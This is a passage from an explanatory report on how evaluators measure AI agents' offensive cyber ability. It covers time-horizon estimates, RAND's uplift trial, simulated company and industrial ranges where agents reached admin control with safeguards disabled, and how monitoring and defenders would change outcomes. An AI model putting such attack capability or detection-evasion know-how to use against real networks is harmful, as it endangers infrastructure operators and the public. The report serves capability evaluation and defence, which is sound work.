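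In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's engine and used it to run code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which contains damage from malicious web pages. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need another exploit to escape the sandbox.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A percentage score applies only to one set of tasks, which makes it difficult to track progress as old tests become too easy. A time horizon instead measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software engineering. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied it to hacking tasks that would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours.

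The evaluator first times experts on each task, or asks them to estimate how long it would take. The model then attempts all the tasks. It usually succeeds more often on short ones, so the evaluator fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time an expert needs and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The evaluator chooses the h and β that best match the recorded successes and failures. The formula uses logarithms so that doubling the expert's time adds the same difficulty whether it goes from 5 minutes to 10 or from 5 hours to 10.

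When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8. There, β(log h − log t) equals log 4, so t = h / 4^(1/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of three hours and β is 1. Its 80% horizon is 180/4, or 45 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is about 95% on a 10-minute task and 20% on a 12-hour one. If β were 0.5, its success rate would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and its 80% horizon would be only about 11 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how long a task they can complete reliably.

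A three-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for three hours. It may finish in a few minutes or use far more steps than a person would.

AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under that limit.

### How quickly the horizon is growing

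To estimate the trend, AISI plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. The curve gives a doubling time of d months, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one.

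Going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one requires about 4.9 doublings, which would take a little over three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster rate. A utility that began replacing its pump controllers after seeing the November estimate might have planned to finish more than a year too late.

Other researchers have reached broadly similar results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the AI safety organisation Lyptus Research. The study involved ten security professionals and put the 50% horizon of the best models tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, at about three hours.

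| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

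AISI doesn't appear to have published a newer doubling time, and its tasks may now be too short to measure one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the February trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt, and the longest takes only 12 hours, so these tasks can't establish whether its true horizon was a day or a month. Later evidence suggests that progress has remained rapid, since Astra has solved a simulated network that Sol never solved, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

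### Weak points of the time horizon

The time a human expert needs for a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for models, which finish some long tasks easily and fail some short ones. The times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks.

Six tasks are also too few to establish 80% reliability. Even if the six are a random sample of long tasks and a model solves all of them every time, it might solve as few as 61% of all such tasks (the lower limit at 95% confidence). More attempts at the same six tasks wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. Evaluators would need more long tasks, and each one takes an expert at least a day to check.

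The trend also depends on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even within that range, the horizon could be growing anywhere from 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold a year. The range reflects only uncertainty from the choice of models, not errors in the human times or the effect of the token limit. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

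Allowing repeated attempts can also change the results. Peters (2025) acknowledges in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* that the original cyber estimates were based on only one attempt per model at each task.

Epoch AI combines about 15 cyber tests into one index so that it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The index can continue when one test saturates, as long as someone adds harder ones. But most of its tests measure exploitation, so it is much less informative about finding flaws or staying hidden, and its scores can't be converted into hours of work.

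### RAND's trial of people with AI help

To measure how much AI helps people hack, AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI. The participants were novices or people with technical backgrounds, a few of whom had some security experience.

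The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. RAND arranged them into three chains, each a complete attack. The people with AI used chatbots based on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical group's by 5. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The estimated gains in chain completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

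AI helped novices most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without making them much better at the later stages.

AI may have made a difference even though the result wasn't statistically significant. Suppose half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and 20% of those without AI finished the easiest chain. An 18-point gain would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +38 points. The trial would have needed roughly 100 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. The harder chains couldn't have shown a moderate uplift however many people took part, because nearly everyone failed them.

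Another problem with the speed comparison is that it includes only people who finished. Some weaker novices may have finished slowly with AI when they would otherwise have given up. Their times would make the AI group look slower, so the real gain in speed could be larger than 2.2 times.

The models' safeguards also reduced the measured uplift. Half the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore estimates the uplift from chatbots with their safeguards on. An attacker using an open-weight model with its refusals removed might have gained more.

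### Whether the result still holds

Newer models have made the trial's results for novices out of date. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions containing no real security knowledge, and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

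The newer models are more capable, but the move from chatbots to agents probably explains part of the change. A novice using a chatbot has to understand its advice, type the commands and work out what went wrong, while an agent does all of this itself. Once an agent can complete a task alone, a novice's uplift is roughly the agent's success rate minus the novice's unaided rate, though it will be lower if novices have trouble getting the agent to run. If 2% of novices could finish a hard chain unaided and the agent succeeded 95% of the time, the uplift could approach 93 percentage points.

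Sperisen and colleagues didn't repeat the trial with new novices, so their claim that anyone able to install Claude Code could solve the challenges is an inference. It is reasonable given how little help the agent needed, but a trial would show how many beginners give up during installation and how many can't get the agent to attack a target that RAND hasn't chosen for them. The challenges also had no defenders, so the result applies best to neglected systems, such as an unpatched server at the water utility.

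In the retest, one model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same target. An evaluator who doesn't restore the target before each attempt may therefore credit a model with work it didn't do. In a real attack, an agent might similarly exploit what an earlier intruder left behind.

RAND's trial didn't cover experts. The best evidence about them comes from companies that used Mythos Preview to check their own software. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms, and their lead developer saw no evidence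 that the model was better than earlier tools.

None of these accounts had a comparison group. Anthropic, which was working with the companies, had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so they may have found more flaws partly because they searched more. They also had full access to their own code and no need to hide. An intelligence service attacking a foreign water company might gain less from AI, though it might gain more if each specialist supervised dozens of agents.

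A trial could settle some of this with fewer people than RAND needed. Each expert would attack several targets of matched difficulty, half with AI and half without, in random order. Comparing each expert's results with and without AI removes much of the variation in skill between people. The targets would have to be hard enough that some experts fail without AI, and some targets should have defenders watching. The evaluator would record how many targets each expert broke into and how many they could handle at once.

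## Testing whole attacks on simulated company networks

The five-stage attack on the water utility is a simplified example, and an attack on a company network can take dozens of steps. If an attack takes 32 steps and failures are independent, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete the attack only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it will do so about 72% of the time. Two models that score almost the same on separate tasks can therefore differ nearly fourfold in how often they complete a whole attack.

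If the agent with the 95% success rate had a second, independent attempt at every step, it would complete the attack about 92% of the time. Second attempts usually help less than that because models often fail the same task repeatedly, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on SRE-Bench. An agent can also abandon a blocked route and look for another.

Some abilities matter only over a whole attack. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) mentions backtracking, as well as finding a weakness in one part of a network and using it in another. An AI agent may also need to use a password it read hours earlier, or recognise that a promising approach isn't working.

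In spring 2026, puzzle scores were a poor guide to how models performed on whole attacks. GPT-5.5 outperformed Claude Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but it completed AISI's simulated company attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. A difference of one success could easily be luck, but Mythos Preview's success rate on the whole attack was also far below its 73% on expert-level puzzles.

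### How engineers build a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated network where evaluators can try whole attacks without harming anyone. Ghanem points out that a typical hacking puzzle has only a few Linux machines, all able to reach one another. A company network has Windows computers, firewalls between departments and many machines that are useless to an intruder. To reproduce such a network, AISI runs virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software, on powerful physical servers. This lets it use almost any operating system and install the monitoring tools a company would have.

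The builders also create accounts with different rights and fill the machines with documents, because an intruder learns a lot by reading. In Ghanem's example, a file on one machine reveals the layout of another part of the network. Some software generates ranges automatically by combining standard weaknesses, but it has difficulty linking clues in this way.

Ghanem suspects that good ranges are scarce partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Many existing ranges are for training people and often steer them towards a single weakness. According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits SpecterOps, an American security company, with designing and building the ranges for AISI's first study of multi-step attacks.

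The most important design choice is whether to plant a route to the target. With a planted route, the builders leave a series of weaknesses in the network, so they know the attack is possible. They can list its steps, time a human expert on each one and see where an agent gets stuck. But the agent is looking for weaknesses that were left for it to find. Without a planted route, the builders secure the network as well as they can, so a success is much better evidence that the agent can find its own way in. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may have been no way in.

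Here is how an evaluator might score the criminal group's attack on the water utility's office network. The attack starts from a foothold on the billing clerk's computer, and the network contains a planted route for the attacker to find. The expert times are assumptions.

| Stage | Milestone | How the range confirms it | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance inside the network | Identify the file server and the backups | The agent names both machines correctly | 1 hour |
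| Privileges | Gain an administrator's rights on an office computer | The agent changes a setting that only an administrator can change | 3 hours |
| Movement | Reach the file server | The agent returns a random number stored there for this attempt | 2 hours |
| Movement | Reach the backups | The agent returns a second random number | 3 hours |
| Effect | Lock the dummy files and their backups | A program checks that both sets have changed | 1 hour |

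An agent that reached the file server and stopped would have passed three of the five milestones and done six of the ten hours of expert work. The utility could still have restored its files from the backups, so the extortion would probably have failed. Milestones show how far an agent has progressed, but the evaluator still has to decide which of them would hurt the victim.

Between attempts, the evaluator restores every machine from a saved copy, which prevents the kind of carry-over that affected RAND's retest. The range records the agent's commands, the traffic between machines and any security alerts. Reviewers use these logs to check that a success wasn't caused by a quirk of the set-up. When there are hundreds of attempts, another AI model can read the logs first and summarise where the agents got stuck. Ghanem adds that defenders can use the same records to learn what an AI intruder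 looks like on their network.

### The Last Ones

AISI's first simulated company network, The Last Ones, has a built-in 32-step attack route from reconnaissance to full control of the network. According to NIST, the network has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of the range, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps.

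Those 22 steps were 69% of the total, but AISI estimated that they would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all the steps. They would take about 16 minutes each on average, compared with about 48 minutes for each of the last ten. The step count therefore made the model look closer to finishing than it was.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Both models had up to 100 million tokens, and larger budgets improve results, so the Opus figure isn't comparable with its earlier 9.8.

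Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps across its ten runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. If all 32 steps had been equally hard, a model with a 30% completion rate would have averaged about 12 steps in its failed runs. The failures therefore seem to have clustered later in the attack, where the human estimates also suggest the steps are harder. On a real network, an intruder who completed 18 steps might already have found something worth stealing.

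A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to AISI's report as quoted by Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It was also the first model to complete AISI's industrial range. If every step were equally hard, increasing the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%. But each version made only ten attempts, so luck could explain much of the difference.

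By April AISI had also raised its estimate of how long a human would need from 14 hours to 20, although the number of steps was the same. Measured in hours of human work, a model that finished the range would have seemed 43% more capable, even if it hadn't changed. Evaluators can avoid this by recalculating older results whenever they revise a human estimate.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It then built several harder ones in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, says the aim is to test whether a model can find and exploit a route that nobody planted.

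*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SpecterOps helped AISI build the range and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each have their own system for controlling accounts. Administrators use a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes messages harder to forge or read, and security software on the machines tries to detect and block hostile activity. The range is much better protected than the fictional water utility.

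Each agent started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials or internet access. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI gave it no advice about how to do this.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
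| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared that time with the five months AISI spent designing and securing the range, which is different work from breaking into it. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack Zero Energy from the same starting point.

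Both Astra models did what AISI called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about how the protected systems worked, tested those hypotheses with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges. Closing well-known attack routes may therefore not be enough against an agent that can look for new ones.

According to Thesis9, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, particularly the part of the definition about devising and carrying out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra had more strongly supported the other part, which concerns zero-days. Zero Energy adds evidence for the end-to-end part, although the agents didn't have to do all the work of getting in from outside.

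The two Astra models had the same success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times faster and 2.6 times cheaper. The number of completed runs doesn't show how close Sol came to succeeding, and AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. OpenAI released Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A government that waited for the first few successes on this range before preparing would have seen results go from no successes to success in every run between those two releases.

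AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI can no longer use the range to tell which of the best models is more likely to succeed. At the median prices, all 23 successful runs would have cost about $7,000, which is very little compared with the five months of specialist work on the range.

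### What Zero Energy left out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rate is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who want wider access.

A misconfigured router in the range also let the agents reach protected internal services directly, although the designers meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. AISI says the agents effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence about gaining privileges and moving through a network, but weak evidence about breaking in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

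The head start matters less where an intruder could easily get a foothold. At the water utility, an intruder might do so by stealing the pump contractor's password, and the rest of the attack would then resemble what AISI tested. A company that requires a physical security key for every remote login would have less reason to trust its inner defences than before, but the test is no evidence that an agent could get past the login.

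Other technical differences also made the range easier to attack. Zorz reports that AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials because it didn't work well on nested virtual machines. The systems also lacked security fixes issued from September 2026 onwards. Many real organisations are further behind on updates than that, so the missing fixes weaken the result as evidence about well-run companies more than about neglected ones.

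The range was also smaller and tidier than most company networks. It had no forgotten old systems, no employees for the agent to deceive and no cloud services. AISI considers the lack of cloud services unusual today, and the test doesn't show how the agents would perform on a network that depends on them. A larger network would have taken longer to explore but would probably have contained more mistakes.

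The agents also only had to take control of the research systems. They didn't have to copy data out, keep their access for a month or interrupt the business. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker either. For these reasons, it describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. This is fair for the stages the agents completed, since a better harness or a skilled human guide could only improve on what they did, but the test provides no evidence of how the models would perform at the stages it left out.

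No security team was watching, and this is the most serious limit.

### An open-weight model on a hardened network

A week after publishing the Zero Energy results, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges that were better protected than The Last Ones. The first, Doing Life, represents a small company that has followed baseline security guidance. Faisal explains in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) that every machine runs real-time antivirus and the network has no weaker login methods for an intruder to use.

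Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). These scores are too close to rank the two models. Neither completed Zero Energy.

AISI used the same agent set-up for Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi as Moonshot released it, and Kimi still didn't refuse any of the tasks. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to jailbreak Kimi, as they would the Astra models. Moonshot published Kimi's files in November.

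Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If the seven failed attempts cost the same, the attacker would pay about $140 for each success. In the worked example for the water utility, the criminals' agent crossed the threshold if a success cost less than £400, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross it on a network like Doing Life. The calculation leaves out the cost of gaining a foothold and the chance that a failed attempt alerts the victim. Even so, this result matters more to small infrastructure operators than Zero Energy does, because criminals can already download the model and many operators are no better protected than the network it attacked.

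The two groups of models still perform very differently on Zero Energy. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could sometimes get through a network with basic protections, while the Astra models got through a carefully designed one every time. An organisation that moved from basic protections to a carefully designed network would still be better protected against the open-weight model, at least for now.

### What live defenders would change

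Real companies have people who notice intruders and remove them, which is a fair objection to these tests. Ghanem said in early 2025 that an agent's ability to avoid monitoring was probably the first thing to check when evaluating these risks. In April 2026, AISI was planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI agent investigated suspicious activity or responded to it.

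When a network is defended, a slower attack is more likely to be caught. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing the agent and shutting it out. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would succeed about 20% of the time. One that takes 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would succeed about 1% of the time. An attack as fast as the quickest run would succeed about 57% of the time. Two models that both solved the undefended range every time would therefore have very different chances of success against this security team.

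Mistakes also set an agent back further when a network has defenders. In an undefended range, an agent can try a step ten times and lose only time. On a monitored network, each failed login or blocked program may alert the defenders, who can then undo the agent's earlier steps by changing passwords or disconnecting a machine. The second attempts that raised the completion rate from 19% to 92% in the opening example could therefore reveal the agent.

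Irregular's results suggest that this would hurt GPT-6 Astra's performance, because the model was much weaker at evading detection than at attacking networks. NCSC's description of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks as noisy supports the same conclusion. But neither Irregular's short tasks nor the autumn attacks show how well the best models could hide during a long attack if that were part of their goal. The agents on Zero Energy were instructed to gain control but had no instructions to avoid detection.

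Researchers have begun to test attacking agents against AI defenders. In one set of 20 experiments, agents imitated five well-known hacking groups on two simulated networks protected by monitoring software and AI agents. Each of the ten attacks on a company network compromised between 2 and 12 machines, whereas all ten on a military network failed. So an AI defender doesn't guarantee safety, and the network it defends may matter as much as the defender. These experiments don't show how well an experienced human team would defend against the models that solved Zero Energy.

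To find out, AISI could run Zero Energy under three conditions: with its present automated protection, with an AI defender, and with a human team. In each condition, AISI would tell half the agents to avoid detection. Twelve attacks at GPT-6.2 Astra's median length would keep a human team on duty for about 185 hours. The team shouldn't know when an attack will start, or they will watch more closely than people do on an ordinary night. The network would also need simulated employees who log in, open files and forget their passwords. Without that activity, almost anything the agent did would look suspicious, and the defenders would seem better than they are.

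An easier first step would be to give security staff the logs from attacks AISI has already run, mixed with logs of normal work, and record when they would have raised the alarm. This would show whether defenders had minutes or hours to act before the agent gained control, though not how an agent would react to being discovered.

Many infrastructure operators have no security staff who could take part in that test. If an attack starts when the water utility's two IT staff go home at six on a Friday evening, an agent working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed would finish at about half past nine on Saturday morning. A range with automated protection and no security team is a fairly realistic test for such an operator. For a bank or a defence ministry with analysts on duty all night, AISI's results show what an intruder could do if the analysts missed the attack, but not how often they would miss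 it.

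## Testing attacks on industrial control systems

The Astra models broke into an office network in AISI's Zero Energy range. An intruder would still have to cross from that network into the control system, find the right controllers and send commands to stop the water utility's pumps.

### What a physical process adds

Industrial control systems vary much more than office networks, most of which run the same few operating systems. A pumping station may have 20-year-old controllers from a maker that the next station doesn't use, and they communicate through specialised protocols (formats for messages between machines). A language model's training data probably contains far less about these than about Windows. But old equipment can also make an attack easier, because many older controllers carry out any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it.

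Sending a command to a controller is easier than knowing which one to send. A controller stores its readings and settings as numbers, and a value of 65 might be a pump's speed, a tank's level or a temperature. The engineers' drawings show what each number represents. Without them, an agent may have full access to a controller and still not know how to cause a particular effect.

Plants also have safety systems that work separately from the normal controls. For example, a power station has protection that cuts off the steam if a turbine spins too fast. An attacker has to defeat that protection to wreck the turbine, but may only need to trigger it to stop the turbine. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers shut the plant down, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake.

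People on site can notice that a gauge reading differs from the one on a screen, press a stop button, or open a valve by hand. How much they can do depends on what the intruder has changed.

| Outcome at the water utility | What the intruder has to do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Billing stops | Control office computers | Backups |
| Managers stop the pumps as a precaution | Control office computers and leave staff unsure whether the control system is safe | Running the pumps by hand |
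| Operators lose their screens | Reach the control system | Local controllers that keep working; visits to each station |
| Pumps stop | Identify the pump controllers and change what they do | Stored water; restarting by hand |
| Unsafe water reaches customers | Change the treatment, keep it changed and hide this from staff | Physical limits on dosing equipment, separate alarms, laboratory samples |

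NCSC's forecast of AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years could come true with nothing worse than the first outcome.

Even stopping the pumps might not leave anyone without water. If the utility's customers use 60 million litres a day and its full reservoirs hold 40 million, the supply would last about 16 hours after every pump stopped. A hacker who kept a pump stopped for an hour would pass the test proposed earlier for the utility, but customers wouldn't notice. Evaluators need to simulate the reservoirs and the staff as well as the pump, or they will mistake minor disruptions for disasters.

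### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is AISI's seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released up to February 2026 on it. The most recent completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step. Earlier models couldn't reliably complete any.

In April, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested also failed to complete the range. In May, according to AISI, a newer version became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 did not complete it.

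Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The improvement over April could be partly luck. If both versions were equally capable and each made ten attempts, all three successes would come from the newer one about 11% of the time.

GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview both got stuck on the ordinary computer systems they had to get through before reaching the control system. AISI therefore warned that the April failure didn't necessarily show that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

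The May result has a similar problem. The newer version could have reached the control system in all ten attempts and succeeded there 30% of the time, or reached it in only three and succeeded every time. The completion rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the model would be much more dangerous to a plant whose controllers an attacker can reach directly. AISI could distinguish between the two by starting some attempts inside the control system.

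Step counts and completion rates also don't show whether the models took the route the designers intended. An agent might, for example, skip the operators' screens and send commands straight to a controller. If this works only because the test range lacks a firewall that real plants have, the test overstates the danger. If real plants lack the firewall too, the agent has found a weakness their owners need to know about.

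AISI doesn't appear to have published a newer Cooling Tower result, so there is no public score for either Astra model. Both are much better than GPT-5.5 at attacking company networks, the part of Cooling Tower where GPT-5.5 got stuck, so they would very likely do better on this test too. But their Zero Energy results can't show how they would handle a controller.

### Control-system tests outside AISI

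The most worrying results come from Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works for the US government. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated laboratory. ("OT", or operational technology, is equipment that controls physical processes.) Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, the models reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They found another way when blocked, and they moved physical equipment.

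Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that the 16 minutes included moving the equipment, while Townsend reports that they covered only reaching the control network. Either way, defenders would have very little chance of catching the agent in that time. A security team with a 10% chance each hour of noticing it, as in the earlier example, would miss it about 97% of the time. Booz Allen sells protection for these systems, so it benefits from alarming results. But moving real equipment is stronger evidence than a model's description of how it would do so.

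Frenos, another security company, tested only the planning of attacks. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model scored 5.2%.

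Frenos collected 2,520 attempts at complete plans. If it divided them equally among the models, each made 252, which is enough to estimate the leading models' success rates on these tasks to within about 4 percentage points. It is less certain whether the plans would work on real equipment. Frenos also withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the test or explain why some frontier models did so badly. Its harness was fairly simple, and a better one might have raised the scores.

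AI can also help people attack the controllers themselves. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers of a kind that water utilities use. Six weeks before the Booz Allen results, Fadilpašić (2026) judged the situation "not disastrous just yet" in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*.

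Public benchmarks for control systems are much less developed than those for browsers and office networks. The closest thing to a common set of tasks may be an annual hacking contest run by Dragos, an industrial security company. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* says that Alias's own AI agent completed 32 of the 34 challenges in 2025 and led the contest for a time. The challenges were puzzles with known solutions in simulated industrial settings, so the score is weak evidence of whether the agent could keep a real pump stopped.

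### What the US national laboratories have tested

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude in summer 2025 to attack a detailed model of a water treatment plant. The laboratory operates the model for CISA, the US cyber defence agency. The researchers wanted to recreate attacks quickly so that they could change the plant's defences and try again. They built a harness with ready-made tools for common steps. When one tool failed, Claude switched to another known way to bypass the same Windows security feature.

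The laboratory estimated that recreating an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. If "several weeks" meant three 40-hour weeks, the work went 40 times faster. Much of the saving may have come from the ready-made tools, and an attacker would need the skill to build similar ones. But the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, which is far behind today's models.

The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Lawrence Livermore's Mjölnir testbed, which evaluates AI that helps run the energy system. Tests there could show whether a grid operator's AI assistant is safe to install, but not how well a hostile agent could attack the grid.

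### Simulated plants, real controllers and full rigs

Evaluators can rarely test attacks on a working plant. *ICS-SimLab* (2025) calls doing so unrealistic and sometimes hazardous, and proposes a testbed made entirely of software. Programs imitate the controllers, the network and the physical process, each in its own container (a small, isolated software environment). Evaluators can run many copies at once and restore them quickly. But a simulated controller lacks the real one's flaws unless its programmer included them. An odd message may crash the real controller but not the simulated one, or the reverse.

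Engineers can test attacks on real controllers without running a physical plant by connecting the controllers to a computer that simulates the water or steam. When a controller opens a simulated valve, the computer calculates the new pressure and sends it back. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* describes a platform that can combine real and emulated equipment in this way. These tests include the controllers' real flaws and timing, but their realism depends on how accurately the engineers' equations describe the physical process.

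A full test rig has real pumps, pipes or generators. The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) has physical testbeds for water treatment, water distribution and electric power. Under the schedule in SUTD's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025), attacking teams had one hour on the power system alone, then three hours with access to all the systems. For NATO's 2026 Locked Shields exercise, the SANS Institute, a training body, was to provide a working power generation system for 16 teams to defend, according to Computer Weekly.

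In 2021, MITRE tested security products from five companies. Its engineers copied the Triton attackers' methods against the control system of an industrial burner and recorded which steps each product detected. The test was realistic because it was based on a documented attack, but it couldn't show what a different attacker would invent. Someone evaluating an AI agent could give it the same goal without describing how the original attack worked, then compare its methods with the human attackers'.

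The costs below are rough estimates for a test of one pumping station.

| Testbed | Cost | Fidelity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Months of engineering, then very little for each extra copy | Good for networks and operators' screens; weak on equipment flaws and timing | No physical danger, though the agent still needs containment |
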